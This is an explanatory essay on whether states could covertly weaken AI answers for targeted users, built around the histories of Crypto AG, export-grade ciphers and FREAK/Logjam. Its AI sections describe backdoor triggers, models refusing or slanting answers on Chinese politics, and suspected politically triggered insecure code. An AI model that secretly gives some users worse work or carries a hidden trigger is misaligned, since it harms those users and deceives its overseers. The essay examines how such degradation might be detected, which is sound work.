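# Could states secretly weaken AI answers? Lessons from subverted cryptography

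## What covert degradation means and the terms needed to follow it

Covert degradation means making a product or an answer worse for chosen users while it appears normal to them. In the twentieth century, states did this to encryption products that foreign governments and companies bought. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether anything similar happens in AI models, which people use to write software and look things up.

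Suppose a Tibetan exile group asks an AI model to build its website. The model might refuse, fill the history page with Beijing's account of Tibet, or build a site that appears to work but stores members' passwords insecurely. After a refusal, the group would look for another tool. Members would notice the slant when they read the history page, but not the insecure storage until someone stole the passwords. Only the password flaw could be covert degradation, because the user cannot see it, and it counts only if the model would have done the job better for someone else. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests for this kind of problem, checking whether political words weaken the code written by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model.

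### Refusal, censorship and propaganda

Researchers have documented refusals and slanted answers far better than hidden loss of quality, mostly because refusals and slant are easier to see. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese model BaiChuan refused 60% of the time and DeepSeek about 36%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8%. Pan and Xu define censorship as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out. They note that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the gap.

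Some of the answers they did get were false or evasive. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and replied that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. This comes close to covert degradation, since a reader who has never heard of Liu will notice nothing odd. But the falsehood depends on the topic, so a party official who asked about Liu could get the same false answer as a dissident, and either could expose it with an encyclopaedia. Covert degradation depends instead on who the user is or whom the work is for, and the topic may be as mundane as a payment form.

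Slant can also arise without anyone instructing a model to produce it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), published in Nature, found that commercial models give more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. A state that controls its media can therefore influence models it had no part in building, through the text that developers collect. Fortune (2026) covered a report on ten commercial models from six companies by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The report found that even American models sometimes behaved as though the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere.

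In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say an AI system has integrity if it is free from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its behaviour. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. Systematic political bias is the form of subversion that worries them least, because ordinary evaluations catch it fairly easily. They think performance monitoring would catch sabotage too.

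Covert degradation does not fit neatly into either category. It lowers quality, as sabotage does, but only for some people, so a model's average score might hardly change. The closest match in their scheme is a backdoor, a hidden property of a system that gives an advantage to those who know about it. In a language model, a backdoor usually depends on a trigger, which is a word or circumstance in the input that changes how the model behaves.

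### Encryption, keys and random numbers

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret string of bits (ones and zeros). Designers assume that an opponent may know the scrambling method, so security depends on the key. An opponent who finds no shortcut has to try the possible keys one by one.

This makes key length, the number of bits in the key, the simplest measure of strength. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) points out that each extra bit adds only a little work for the user, while the attacker's work grows exponentially. An attacker therefore has good reason to weaken the product beforehand.

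The Data Encryption Standard, an American cipher of the 1970s, shows how much a shorter key can weaken a cipher. IBM designed it with 64-bit keys. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Losing eight bits cut the number of possible keys by a factor of 256; the NSA's figure would have cut it by a factor of 65,536. Many people suspected that the NSA, and hardly anyone else, could search the keys that remained. Schneier and colleagues do not count this as surreptitious, since anyone who read the standard could see how long the key was. Buyers who can see a weakness can, at least in principle, choose another product.

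A key's advertised length can mislead, though. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines, describes shortening a key's effective length as a popular way to weaken a system. Military machines in the 1980s typically had 128-bit keys, about twice the length needed at the time, but a buyer would learn little about a machine's security from that figure if far fewer of the bits contributed to it.

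The random number generator is the part of a security system that produces the unpredictable numbers from which keys are made. NIST, the American standards agency, notes that common encryption systems need randomly generated keys. Most software generators use a fixed procedure to stretch a small secret value, the seed, into a long run of bits. In a talk on NIST's standards for such generators, McKay (2026) explained that the output has to be unpredictable and unbiased and the seed has to stay secret. Anyone who can predict the output can work out the keys without breaking the cipher. A predictable sequence can look perfectly random to someone who doesn't know how to predict it, and McKay also called it a challenge to gain assurance that a generator provides even a minimum of security.

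In September 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a free operating system, accidentally weakened the random number generator in its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. He had removed some lines that his debugging tools flagged as probable bugs. According to Schneier and colleagues, the change cut the randomness that fed the generator to 15 bits, which leaves 32,768 possibilities, few enough to list in a table. Software still produced keys of the normal length and format, and the fault remained until May 2008.

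### Models, weights and who can change them

A language model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it responds to any input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers produce them. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. In post-training, developers refine the model by fine-tuning it on chosen examples and rewarding the outputs they want. Distillation, a variant that takes fewer resources, trains one model on the answers of another, and some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

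Nobody in this process writes a rule that an inspector could later look up. If a program contains a line that treats Tibetan customers differently, someone who reads the code carefully can find it. In a model that learned the same behavior, it is spread across billions of numbers, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that tampering with training data may leave no obvious trace in those numbers.

Who can see and change a model after release depends on how people get it. A provider runs a hosted model, and users reach it over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor usage, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model altogether. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy.

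Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that an outsider often cannot tell what a hosted product consists of on a given day. Providers have sometimes updated models without announcing it. In one well-known comparison, performance on recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions of the same OpenAI models. Most chat products also place a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's request, and small differences in a prompt can change a model's output a good deal. Filters may also alter the answer before it reaches the user.

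A downloaded model stays fixed, so a weakness in open weights remains in every copy. Anybody may test for it for years, but the developer cannot repair those copies. The host of a model, by contrast, may know which customer is asking, and can change the service and then change it back, leaving outsiders nothing to examine afterwards. Companies also commonly host somebody else's open-weight model and add their own system prompt. A bad answer from such a service could come from the weights or from the host.

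### Why one answer proves little

Suppose the exile group does discover the badly stored passwords. It still has no case, because ordinary models write insecure code for everybody.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write 380,800 programs and tested whether each one worked and whether it withstood an attack. None of the requests asked for secure code, and most people who use these tools don't ask for it either. For the newest flagship model from each of seven developers, between 13% and 28% of single attempts produced a program that worked but failed the security test. Everyday rates may well be lower, because every task involved a security-relevant operation, but customers of any of these companies can still expect to get some working programs with security flaws.

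A vulnerability rate is the share of generated programs that contain a security flaw by a stated test, so it also depends heavily on the test. *Broken by Default* (2026) used formal verification, a mathematical way of checking programs, and found flaws in 48% to 62% of the programs from seven models. Santos de Moura and colleagues mention earlier work on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which an automatic scanner found a particular weakness in 18% of the programs and people reading by hand found it in 74%. Comparing one team's rate for one model with another team's rate for a different model is therefore close to meaningless.

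A hypothetical example shows why a single failure is weak evidence of degradation. Suppose a model writes flawed programs 20% of the time for most customers and 30% of the time for one disfavoured group. A member of that group is then 1.5 times as likely to receive a flawed program as she would be without degradation. If she first put the chance of degradation at 1%, one flawed program should raise her estimate to about 1.5%. Even comparing 100 programs for her group with 100 for everyone else would not settle much, since a gap of ten points or more would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the model treated both groups the same. And 70 of her group's 100 programs have no flaw, which is a large part of why nobody complains.

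A persistent decline may also be unintentional. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that some newer models did worse than their predecessors on particular kinds of flaw, with no sign that anyone intended it. Security results can also vary widely with the programming language alone. When models wrote code to check a digital signature, 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python, mainly because the Python library requires the programmer to specify the algorithm.

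The maker of a hosted product may struggle as much as its customers to tell whether its quality has dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how users complained, correctly, in March and April 2026 that the company's coding tool had got worse. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasoned, a bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a system prompt instruction to be brief. Each affected different users at different times. The company says that it never intentionally degrades its models, and that it found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its tests did not reproduce the problem at first. A deliberate reduction in quality for some customers could have looked much the same to an outsider.

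Researchers avoid some of this difficulty with a paired-prompt test, in which they send a model the same task many times and change only who the work is said to be for. If the flaw rate changes with the customer's name and the sample is large enough, chance and general unreliability are not good explanations, but the test doesn't show why the rate changes.

### Six questions for any case

Schneier and colleagues distinguish the saboteur, who puts a weakness into a product, from the attacker, who later uses it, and from the victim. These may be three unrelated parties. They also compare weaknesses by how hard they are to find, how easily they pass for an honest mistake, how narrowly they hit their target and how far the saboteur can limit who exploits them. Put plainly, and with the aftermath added, this gives six questions:

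1. Who controlled the product?
2. Whom did the weakness target?
3. Who could exploit it?
4. How did it come to light?
5. What evidence of intent exists?
6. What followed?

The Debian fault is a useful test case because it seems to have been unintentional. A single package maintainer controlled the relevant code. The weakness was untargeted and exposed every user of the affected versions. Anyone could exploit it, since doing so required no secret. It was discovered only after about twenty months in public source code, so openness does not guarantee quick discovery. Schneier and colleagues judge that it was very probably an accident, but add that a deliberate version would have been easy to deny. The repair was simple, but many systems went without it for a long time.

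Exclusivity, which intelligence agencies call "nobody but us", means that only the sponsor of a weakness can exploit it. A state would want exclusivity because a weakness that rivals can also exploit endangers its own side along with its targets. In cryptography, a secret number can provide exclusivity. Insecure code from an AI model isn't exclusive by default, because anyone who finds a security hole in a program can exploit it.

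Intent is hard to establish in the AI cases. Training a model on something narrow can produce broad bad behaviour that nobody asked for, an effect known as emergent misalignment, so a model may come to treat some groups worse without being told to. The cryptographic cases, such as the cipher machines of Crypto AG, a company the CIA secretly owned, are largely established, while the evidence for the AI cases ranges from repeated measurements to little more than suspicion. When figures on DeepSeek's code first appeared, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Washington Post, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that people had worried about this sort of thing "largely without evidence".

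## Crypto AG: cipher machines from a company the CIA secretly owned

For most of the Cold War and for years afterward, governments bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in the Swiss canton of Zug, to keep their messages secret. From 1970, the American CIA and West Germany's Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), two of the intelligence services reading those messages, owned the company. Reporters from the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed this in February 2020, using leaked internal histories from both services.

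The best official check on those histories is GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees the country's intelligence services. The delegation obtained the CIA history, nearly a hundred pages long, and had no doubt that it was genuine, though it found the text often vague and sometimes wrong about Switzerland. The central facts are unusually well established for a secret operation.

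### Hagelin's understanding with the Americans

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, got rich in the Second World War by selling the US Army the rights to a portable cipher machine. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who advised the reporters on technical matters, describes what followed. After the war, most countries used Hagelin's machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages encrypted on them. William Friedman, a leading American cryptologist and a friend of Hagelin's, realized that a new model, the CX-52, would stop them. He proposed that Hagelin sell secure machines only to countries the Americans approved, and that the Americans pay him for the lost business.

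Friedman's superiors turned the plan down in 1950 and again in 1951 because they did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin acted as if they had accepted it, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, sending Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine. The arrangement stayed a gentleman's agreement until November 1960, when he signed a contract with the CIA. The contract let him sell anything to NATO countries, Sweden and Switzerland, and a chart set out what he could sell to everyone else. In return he got $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year.

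Until then, the Americans had mainly kept good machines away from certain buyers, but their role grew with the move to electronics. Hagelin's engineers knew cogwheels and had almost no experience with circuits, so the NSA designed the cipher for the company's first electronic machine and delivered it in March 1965. People in the operation called a machine "readable" if the NSA could break its cipher. Now that the NSA was writing the ciphers, Crypto AG could sell readable machines anywhere in the world as its latest and best product.

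### The purchase

In 1967, when Hagelin was in his seventies, French intelligence offered to buy him out jointly with the Germans, and he told the CIA. The Americans refused to have the French as partners but took two years to decide what they wanted instead. According to *Operation Rubicon* (Dobson, 2020), senior NSA officials thought buying the company was unnecessary because most of its customers were too unsophisticated to protect their messages anyway, but the CIA and the BND disagreed.

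The BND took over the shares on 4 June 1970 and passed half of them to the CIA eight days later. Hagelin received 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million. *Operation Rubicon*, in the military magazine Coffee or Die, gives $5.75 million, which is closer to the exchange rate of the time.

The CIA and the BND hid their ownership by using bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds them, and by acting through a Liechtenstein law firm and a German trustee company. The lawyers did not know about the BND, and the trustee did not know about the CIA. Siemens, the German electronics company, had backed out of acting as the official buyer but agreed to advise Crypto AG on new products and to pose as the owner if anybody asked.

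Crypto AG's turnover more than tripled by 1975, and the BND spent its share of the profits on other operations, so customers were funding surveillance of themselves and of others. *Operation Rubicon*, a short summary by Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring for the University of Warwick, puts the number of customer countries at over sixty, while the Washington Post reported more than 120. By 1977 the NSA could read about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29% or less.

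The Soviet Union and China, the two most obvious targets, never bought the machines because they were suspicious of the company's origins (The Guardian, 2020). States were safe from this operation if they distrusted the West enough to refuse a Swiss product and could build their own. Most of the countries it exposed were non-aligned or friendly to the West.

### One catalogue, two grades of security

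Crypto AG sold some equipment that was secure and some whose messages its owners could read, and the owners decided which customers got which. The versions differed in the cipher inside, which a customer could not check from the brochure. The electronic models implemented the cipher in chips and software, and an engineer changed it in one popular model by replacing three memory chips on a circuit board. The CIA and NSA also agreed in the 1960s to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would be told different things about how to use a machine safely.

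NSA visitors to the factory in August 1970 noticed that the engineers made changes for virtually any customer who asked. This alarmed them, since an engineer who didn't know the secret might strengthen a machine that was meant to be weak. But the custom changes must also have provided an innocent explanation if two countries compared their machines and found that they did not match.

Under the original deal, all NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could buy secure equipment. The NSA kept removing allies from this list, including Italy, Greece, Spain, Portugal and Turkey, and by the late 1980s its targets included Belgium and the Vatican. The BND opposed selling machines with breakable encryption to Germany's allies, and the partners argued about it for years.

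### What customers could test

A careful buyer could check that a machine turned plain text into gibberish, that a second machine with the same key turned it back, and that the gibberish looked random. A machine whose messages the NSA could read would pass all of these tests. Peter Jenks, the NSA cryptologist behind the early electronic ciphers, had found a design whose output looked random but which the NSA could exploit. Rumours later spread that the machines secretly transmitted their own keys. Crypto Museum says that one voice encryptor did this, but that the backdoor in the other machines was simply a weaker cipher. Someone who understood the cipher could break it with enough computing power, but an inspector would find no extra part in the machine.

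Even so, some customers found weaknesses. Italy and Egypt had complained about the first electronic machine by 1976. In 1978 two Crypto AG employees who did not know who really owned the company visited Belgrade, where Yugoslav experts showed them how to break another model. The Argentine navy discovered a flaw in the company's flagship series in June 1979 and summoned the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, to Buenos Aires.

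Wagner had a fix ready. Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know the secret, had found the same flaw in February, and the NSA had designed a new version that resisted the attack but that the agency could still break with more effort. The Argentines accepted it. Apparently they mainly wanted to read their neighbours' messages and to be promised that Crypto AG would not tell the neighbours about the flaw.

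Complaints elsewhere often went the same way. Testing could show that a cipher was weak but not that the weakness was deliberate, since ordinary bad design also produces weak ciphers. The supplier apologized, helped quickly, and installed something whose weakness was harder to find. Owning the company gave the intelligence services far more than a single hidden flaw would have, because they heard about each complaint and could usually write the repair.

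The Swiss authorities' investigation should have been a much better test, because they had an insider's account of what to look for. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research correctly told the federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and, on their orders, built weaknesses into machines for export. The police asked the army's signals office for help, but it took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later, GPDel found, the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although it noticed that the circuits did not match the description in the user manual.

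Countries other than the two that had bought Crypto AG could also exploit the weakness in its machines. The owners relied on other countries lacking the skill and computers to do so, because the weakness had no protection like the secret number that people suspect in Dual_EC_DRBG, a later random number standard. During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA refused to help the British read Argentine messages. The Dutch navy, which had worked out how to break the machines, showed the British how to do it instead. The West German, Swedish, Danish, Dutch and French services also shared ways of reading Crypto AG ciphers through an alliance.

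### Why they kept buying

After the Falklands War, Argentina questioned Crypto AG because it had learned that the British and Americans had been reading its messages. The company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor whom the intelligence services had recruited to design ciphers that his colleagues would accept. He told the Argentines that the enemy had broken their old analogue voice scramblers, which were in fact insecure, but that the digital machines were still unbreakable. The Argentines believed him and kept buying the company's machines.

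Widman's job was easier because customers who left had few good alternatives. When Chile threatened to switch to the American firm Datotek, he could confidently warn that Datotek would not get an export licence, because the NSA had a say in the decision. Egypt did switch, to the Austrian company Mils Electronic. According to the leaked documents, Mils was also under Western control, although the extent of that control is unclear. The one strong independent rival was another Swiss firm, Gretag. Crypto AG fought it with price cuts, and a former BND officer also described smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment.

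The alternative was to develop ciphers at home, which required mathematicians that many of these governments did not have. By the late 1980s more of them had the mathematicians, and the NSA saw that it was getting harder to design a weak cipher that would survive academic scrutiny. Iraq largely stopped buying from Crypto AG because Saddam Hussein insisted on domestic production.

Switzerland's reputation also helped. GPDel notes that companies on Swiss soil benefit abroad from the country's image as a neutral state, which makes them attractive as cover. Pride was another factor. When the story came out, the states that had been under surveillance said almost nothing, and Swissinfo, the international service of Swiss public broadcasting, suggested that commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. A defence ministry that suspected its machines in 1985 had a similar reason to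 hope it was wrong.

### Three narrow escapes

In April 1986 a bomb exploded at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers. In a televised speech justifying air strikes on Libya, President Ronald Reagan described messages between Tripoli and the Libyan mission in East Berlin. The Washington Post reported the next day that American intelligence had intercepted and decoded Libyan cables. Anyone who used similar equipment could infer that the Americans could read their messages too. Iran, a loyal Crypto AG customer, questioned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, but did not pursue the matter. In 1988 the Americans decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80% to 90% of the total.

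Iran arrested Bühler in Tehran in March 1992. He knew nothing about the CIA or the BND, and the charges included bribery and drinking alcohol but nothing about rigged machines. The CIA later concluded that the Iranians had probably seized him to trade for a man Switzerland had arrested over the murder of a former Iranian prime minister. If so, the operation's worst crisis was not caused by anyone detecting a weak cipher.

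Iran wanted $1 million to release Bühler. The CIA was willing to pay half, but the White House refused, so the BND paid all of it and Bühler came home in January 1993. Crypto AG fired him two months later, against the wishes of its owners, who thought it safer to keep him on. Bühler talked to the press, contacted the former head of research, and in March 1994 said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND was behind the company.

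The BND was already leaving the partnership. Crypto Museum calls the Bühler affair the turning point, whereas Dobson gives more weight to the strategy of a reunified Germany, which was committing itself to Europe and found it awkward to spy on Italy and Greece. Crypto AG had also stopped making money, which mattered more to the Germans than to the Americans. The CIA bought out the BND for $17.1 million and became sole owner on 30 June 1994. It promised to keep sharing what it learned, but BND sources say the Americans then changed some of the ciphers so that the Germans could no longer read them. The CIA says it kept its promise.

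The Baltimore Sun published better evidence in December 1995. Its investigation drew partly on minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola, the American electronics firm that helped build some of the machines. The minutes listed an NSA cryptologist, Nora Mackebee, alongside three people from Crypto AG. Der Spiegel followed in 1996 with a former employee's account of Mackebee's visits to the factory. The company blamed disgruntled staff and called the rest pure invention. It even argued that no foreign intelligence service could be involved because a Liechtenstein holding company owned the shares.

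The CIA kept Crypto AG for more than twenty years after that. The arrangement seems to have ended because encryption moved into cheap software and governments needed fewer special machines. In January 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur, Andreas Linde, took over the international business, possibly without knowing who was selling it, and former managers bought the part that served Switzerland. The old company went into liquidation.

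Most of the evidence that exposed the operation came from people and documents: a dismissed head of research, a salesman with a grievance, the minutes of a meeting and, eventually, the agencies' own histories. Crypto AG's engineers were in the best position to discover it from the machines alone. Several of them repeatedly saw management replace a strong cipher with a weaker one supplied from outside the company and drew the right conclusion, but they could not prove it.

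### What Switzerland knew

The Swiss federal police investigated again in 1994, after Bühler's accusations. They questioned him and twenty other people connected with the company, but only two of them could describe any tampering. The police closed the case in May 1995 without finding out who owned Crypto AG.

GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had reliable information from the autumn of 1993 that the company belonged to American and German intelligence and exported weak machines. But when the police were investigating, the service told them it had no indication that foreign agencies were behind the company. It wanted to break the weak machines itself, so it collected technical details and customer lists. After 2001 it did so with American consent.

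Only a handful of officials knew. The CIA history claims that Kaspar Villiger, the defence minister at the time of the Bühler affair, learned who owned Crypto AG from a member of its board. Villiger said he did not remember being told, and the delegation could not establish what the two had said to each other. In 2017 the head of the intelligence service, Markus Seiler, refused to accept a written note on the subject. The service did not tell any defence minister about it until 2019, when reporters were already working on the story. The members of parliament responsible for oversight had received a fact sheet in 2007 saying that many manufacturers built weaknesses into equipment for certain customers at the urging of the United States and some of its allies, but it did not name Crypto AG.

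The delegation found that Swiss law allowed the intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to gather information about other countries. It objected that officials had kept something so politically important from their ministers, and it held that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It could reach these findings largely because old files had survived in a converted military bunker. Between 2011 and 2014, the service had destroyed other records of its dealings with foreign partners, which was against the rules.

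### What Switzerland did about it

The government's first measures hurt the wrong people. After a cabinet meeting in December 2019, when press reports were expected soon, the economics ministry suspended the general export licences of Crypto AG's successor companies. Its trade office filed a criminal complaint over the old exports in February 2020. In June the government authorised a prosecution and postponed decisions on the successors' individual export applications until the case was over. In July, Linde's company announced that it would lay off 83 of its 85 staff.

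GPDel found no legal justification for suspending the licences and described the complaint as an obvious attempt to hand a political problem to the courts. Swissinfo reported that it made twelve recommendations. The Swiss government sent its formal reply the following May (Bundesrat, 2021).

The delegation concluded that only Swiss-owned suppliers building their equipment in Switzerland could guarantee secure encryption for the state's own communications. Its own evidence suggests that domestic supply isn't enough. As far as any check has shown, the foreign-owned Crypto AG never sold the Swiss authorities a weak machine, but another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure equipment to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. Swiss television later identified that company as Omnisec, and Crypto Museum lists it as CIA-owned too. The Swiss were protected because their experts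 could examine what they bought and sometimes influence its design. The delegation adds that the ability to check a cipher machine is inseparable from the ability to exploit its weaknesses. Few of Crypto AG's other customers had much ability to do either.

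## Export-grade ciphers: weak encryption required for foreign customers

While the CIA was secretly selling weak encryption machines through a Swiss company, American law openly required something similar of American companies. For most of the 1990s, a firm that wanted to sell encryption abroad generally had to offer a weaker version than the one it sold at home. Companies complained about the rule in public, and at least one published a technical account of how it complied. Even so, many foreign customers did not know which version they were using.

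### Encryption as a munition

In 1992 the International Traffic in Arms Regulations listed encryption as auxiliary military equipment, with exceptions for uses such as cash machines. According to *A History of Cryptographic Backdoors*, a lecture by the University of California San Diego cryptographer Heninger, encryption software needed an individual export licence until 1994. That year the State Department began letting companies export approved software to approved countries without individual licences, and companies understood that a cipher with a 40-bit key would get approval.

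A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try them all in about 18 minutes, and on average finds the right one in half that time. The same machine would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key, nearly a trillion times the age of the universe. The export versions of the Netscape and Microsoft browsers nominally used 128-bit keys, but they sent 88 of those bits in the open with each message, which left only 40 for an eavesdropper to find.

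The 40-bit limit applied to ciphers in which both sides share one secret key. Two strangers on the internet first have to agree on that key, and they often used RSA to do so. An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can factor that number can work out the private key. Export versions typically limited the number to 512 bits, or about 155 decimal digits. This length can't be compared directly with the 40-bit limit, because factoring a number takes much less work than trying every possible key of the same length.

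In 1995 Netscape built both grades into SSL, its protocol for secure web connections. A browser and a website began by choosing a cipher they both supported. American browsers could use full-strength ciphers but export browsers were limited to weak ones, so a site with customers everywhere had to support both. The reasoning, as Heninger explains it, was that a large government could break the weak mode if it spent enough but the public could not, so ordinary consumers would be safe.

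### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

By 1996 customers no longer trusted 40-bit encryption. Ray Ozzie, whose company developed the email and collaboration program Lotus Notes, told a security conference that January that nobody regarded it as secure. *Only NSA can listen, so that's OK* (Campbell, 1999) quotes him as saying that customers wanted Lotus to stop calling it encryption and sell it as "data scrambling" instead.

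Lotus negotiated a compromise with the American government. Kaufman (1996), the product's security project leader, described it in a paper the same month. The new International Edition used 64-bit keys. Whenever it created a key to keep data confidential, it encrypted 24 of the key's 64 bits with a public key the government had supplied and attached the result to the data. Only the holder of the matching private key could decrypt those 24 bits.

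An ordinary eavesdropper therefore had to search 2⁶⁴ keys, which would take the billion-a-second machine about 585 years. The American government could recover the 24 bits and search the remaining 40 in 18 minutes, which is 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, times faster. The recipient's copy of the program refused to decrypt a message unless the attachment was present and correct, so a user could not get round the scheme by altering the sender's copy alone.

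Kaufman presented this as the best security Lotus could legally sell, and said the company still opposed the rules. The new version protected a foreign ministry much better than a 40-bit key against criminals, but no better against the NSA. The attachment also affected some Americans, since only data used entirely within the North American Edition lacked it. An American company that exchanged confidential documents with its Swedish office was presumably giving the government the same 24 bits.

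The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported the arrangement in November 1997, and Metzger (1997) forwarded an English translation to a cryptography mailing list in *The Key Escrow Shoe Drops in Sweden*. Sweden had 400,000 to 500,000 Notes users, including all 349 members of parliament, 15,000 tax agency employees and staff at the defence department. The defence department's head of data security said he had not known about it. A Lotus vice president confirmed the scheme when asked, but the company could not say which American authorities held the key or what rules governed its use.

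Kaufman's paper had been public for almost two years by then, and cryptographers had read it, but a defence department that depended on the product had not. Lotus later made the information harder to find. In 1999, Campbell found that the company's website listed 64-bit keys for the export version and called the scheme "Workgroup Differential", a meaningless name. The original papers had disappeared from the web. The German defence ministry was among the product's users. The stated key length was accurate, but a buyer who read only the website would have overestimated the key's strength.

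### Clipper, and why the rules changed

The American government also wanted access to encrypted communications at home. From 1993 the NSA promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with an 80-bit key and sent a copy of the key with each call, in a form that law enforcement with a warrant could decrypt. Cryptographers call this key escrow. In 1994 Matt Blaze published a flaw that let users keep the encryption while evading the escrow. Software makers rejected similar proposals for their own products, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996.

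The export rules lasted longer but came under pressure from several sides. In 1996 a California judge ruled in Bernstein v. United States that code is speech and that the arms regulations were therefore unconstitutional as applied to encryption software. The Commerce Department took over responsibility for encryption exports the same year. Software companies said they were losing sales, and many foreign governments imposed no such limits on the companies' rivals. Kaufman also argued that weak encryption left banks and hospitals exposed to criminals, who could now attack them from the other side of the world.

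The technical basis of the policy was also failing. In 1999 researchers publicly factored a 512-bit number for the first time, so governments were no longer the only ones who could break encryption of this strength. The Commerce Department loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000. It is hard to say how much each of these pressures contributed, since Heninger's chronology doesn't rank them. Some controls remained, and the department's March 2021 control list still used thresholds of 56 bits for shared-key ciphers and 512 bits for RSA.

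Kaufman, who opposed the policy, conceded in 1996 that it had worked by one important measure. No encryption system had come into mass use worldwide, and most communications were still unencrypted, which benefited the agencies that wanted the policy.

### The weak modes in 2015

When the rules changed, nobody had to remove the export ciphers from existing software. TLS, the successor to SSL, had included them in its first version in 1999, and website operators kept them available so that old browsers could still connect. Modern browsers never requested them, so an operator who noticed the setting could reasonably have thought it harmless.

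On 3 March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK (Factoring Attack on RSA-EXPORT Keys). Karthikeyan Bhargavan of the French institute INRIA and his colleagues had discovered that many browsers would accept an export-grade key they had not requested. An attacker between a browser and a website could break the weak key and decrypt the traffic, according to the CERT Coordination Center's security bulletin *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). By then, Heninger notes, anyone could factor a 512-bit RSA number in three to four hours for $75 of rented computing.

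Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015), a team at the University of Michigan, scanned the internet every day to see how many servers still accepted the export ciphers. On the day of the announcement the figures were:

- 36.7% of secure web servers whose certificates browsers trusted
- 26.3% of all secure web servers
- 9.6% of secure servers at the million most popular domains

A connection was at risk only if the browser also had the bug, but the affected browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android. Operators acted quickly once they knew, and the first figure fell to 6.5%. The figure for popular domains fell more slowly, to 8.5%. On 10 March the team's list of exposed sites still included the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan. LWN, a news site about Linux, pointed out that the NSA's own website had been vulnerable.

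Logjam, a related attack from the same year, exploited a flaw in the TLS protocol itself, so even a browser that followed the standard correctly could be vulnerable. It targeted Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for two strangers to agree on a secret key, in which both sides calculate with a large prime number that can be public. Export versions limited the prime to 512 bits, and the flaw let an attacker in the middle force a normal connection down to that size (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*).

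Most of the computation needed to break Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the results. The researchers needed a week of computing for one 512-bit prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. The results could be reused widely because 82% of the vulnerable servers shared a single prime, which was built into many versions of the Apache server software. Among the million most popular domains, 8.4% of secure sites were vulnerable. The major browsers responded by refusing short primes.

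Both attacks worked regardless of where the victim lived. An American using a current American browser to visit an American government site could end up with the weak encryption that Washington had once required for foreign customers. The software couldn't detect a user's nationality. It chose the encryption through a negotiation, which an attacker could interfere with.

### GEA-1: 64 bits on paper, 40 in practice

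Anyone who read the specification of an export browser could see how weak its encryption was. In the same decade, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which sets standards for mobile phones and radios, adopted two ciphers whose weakness was hidden in the design.

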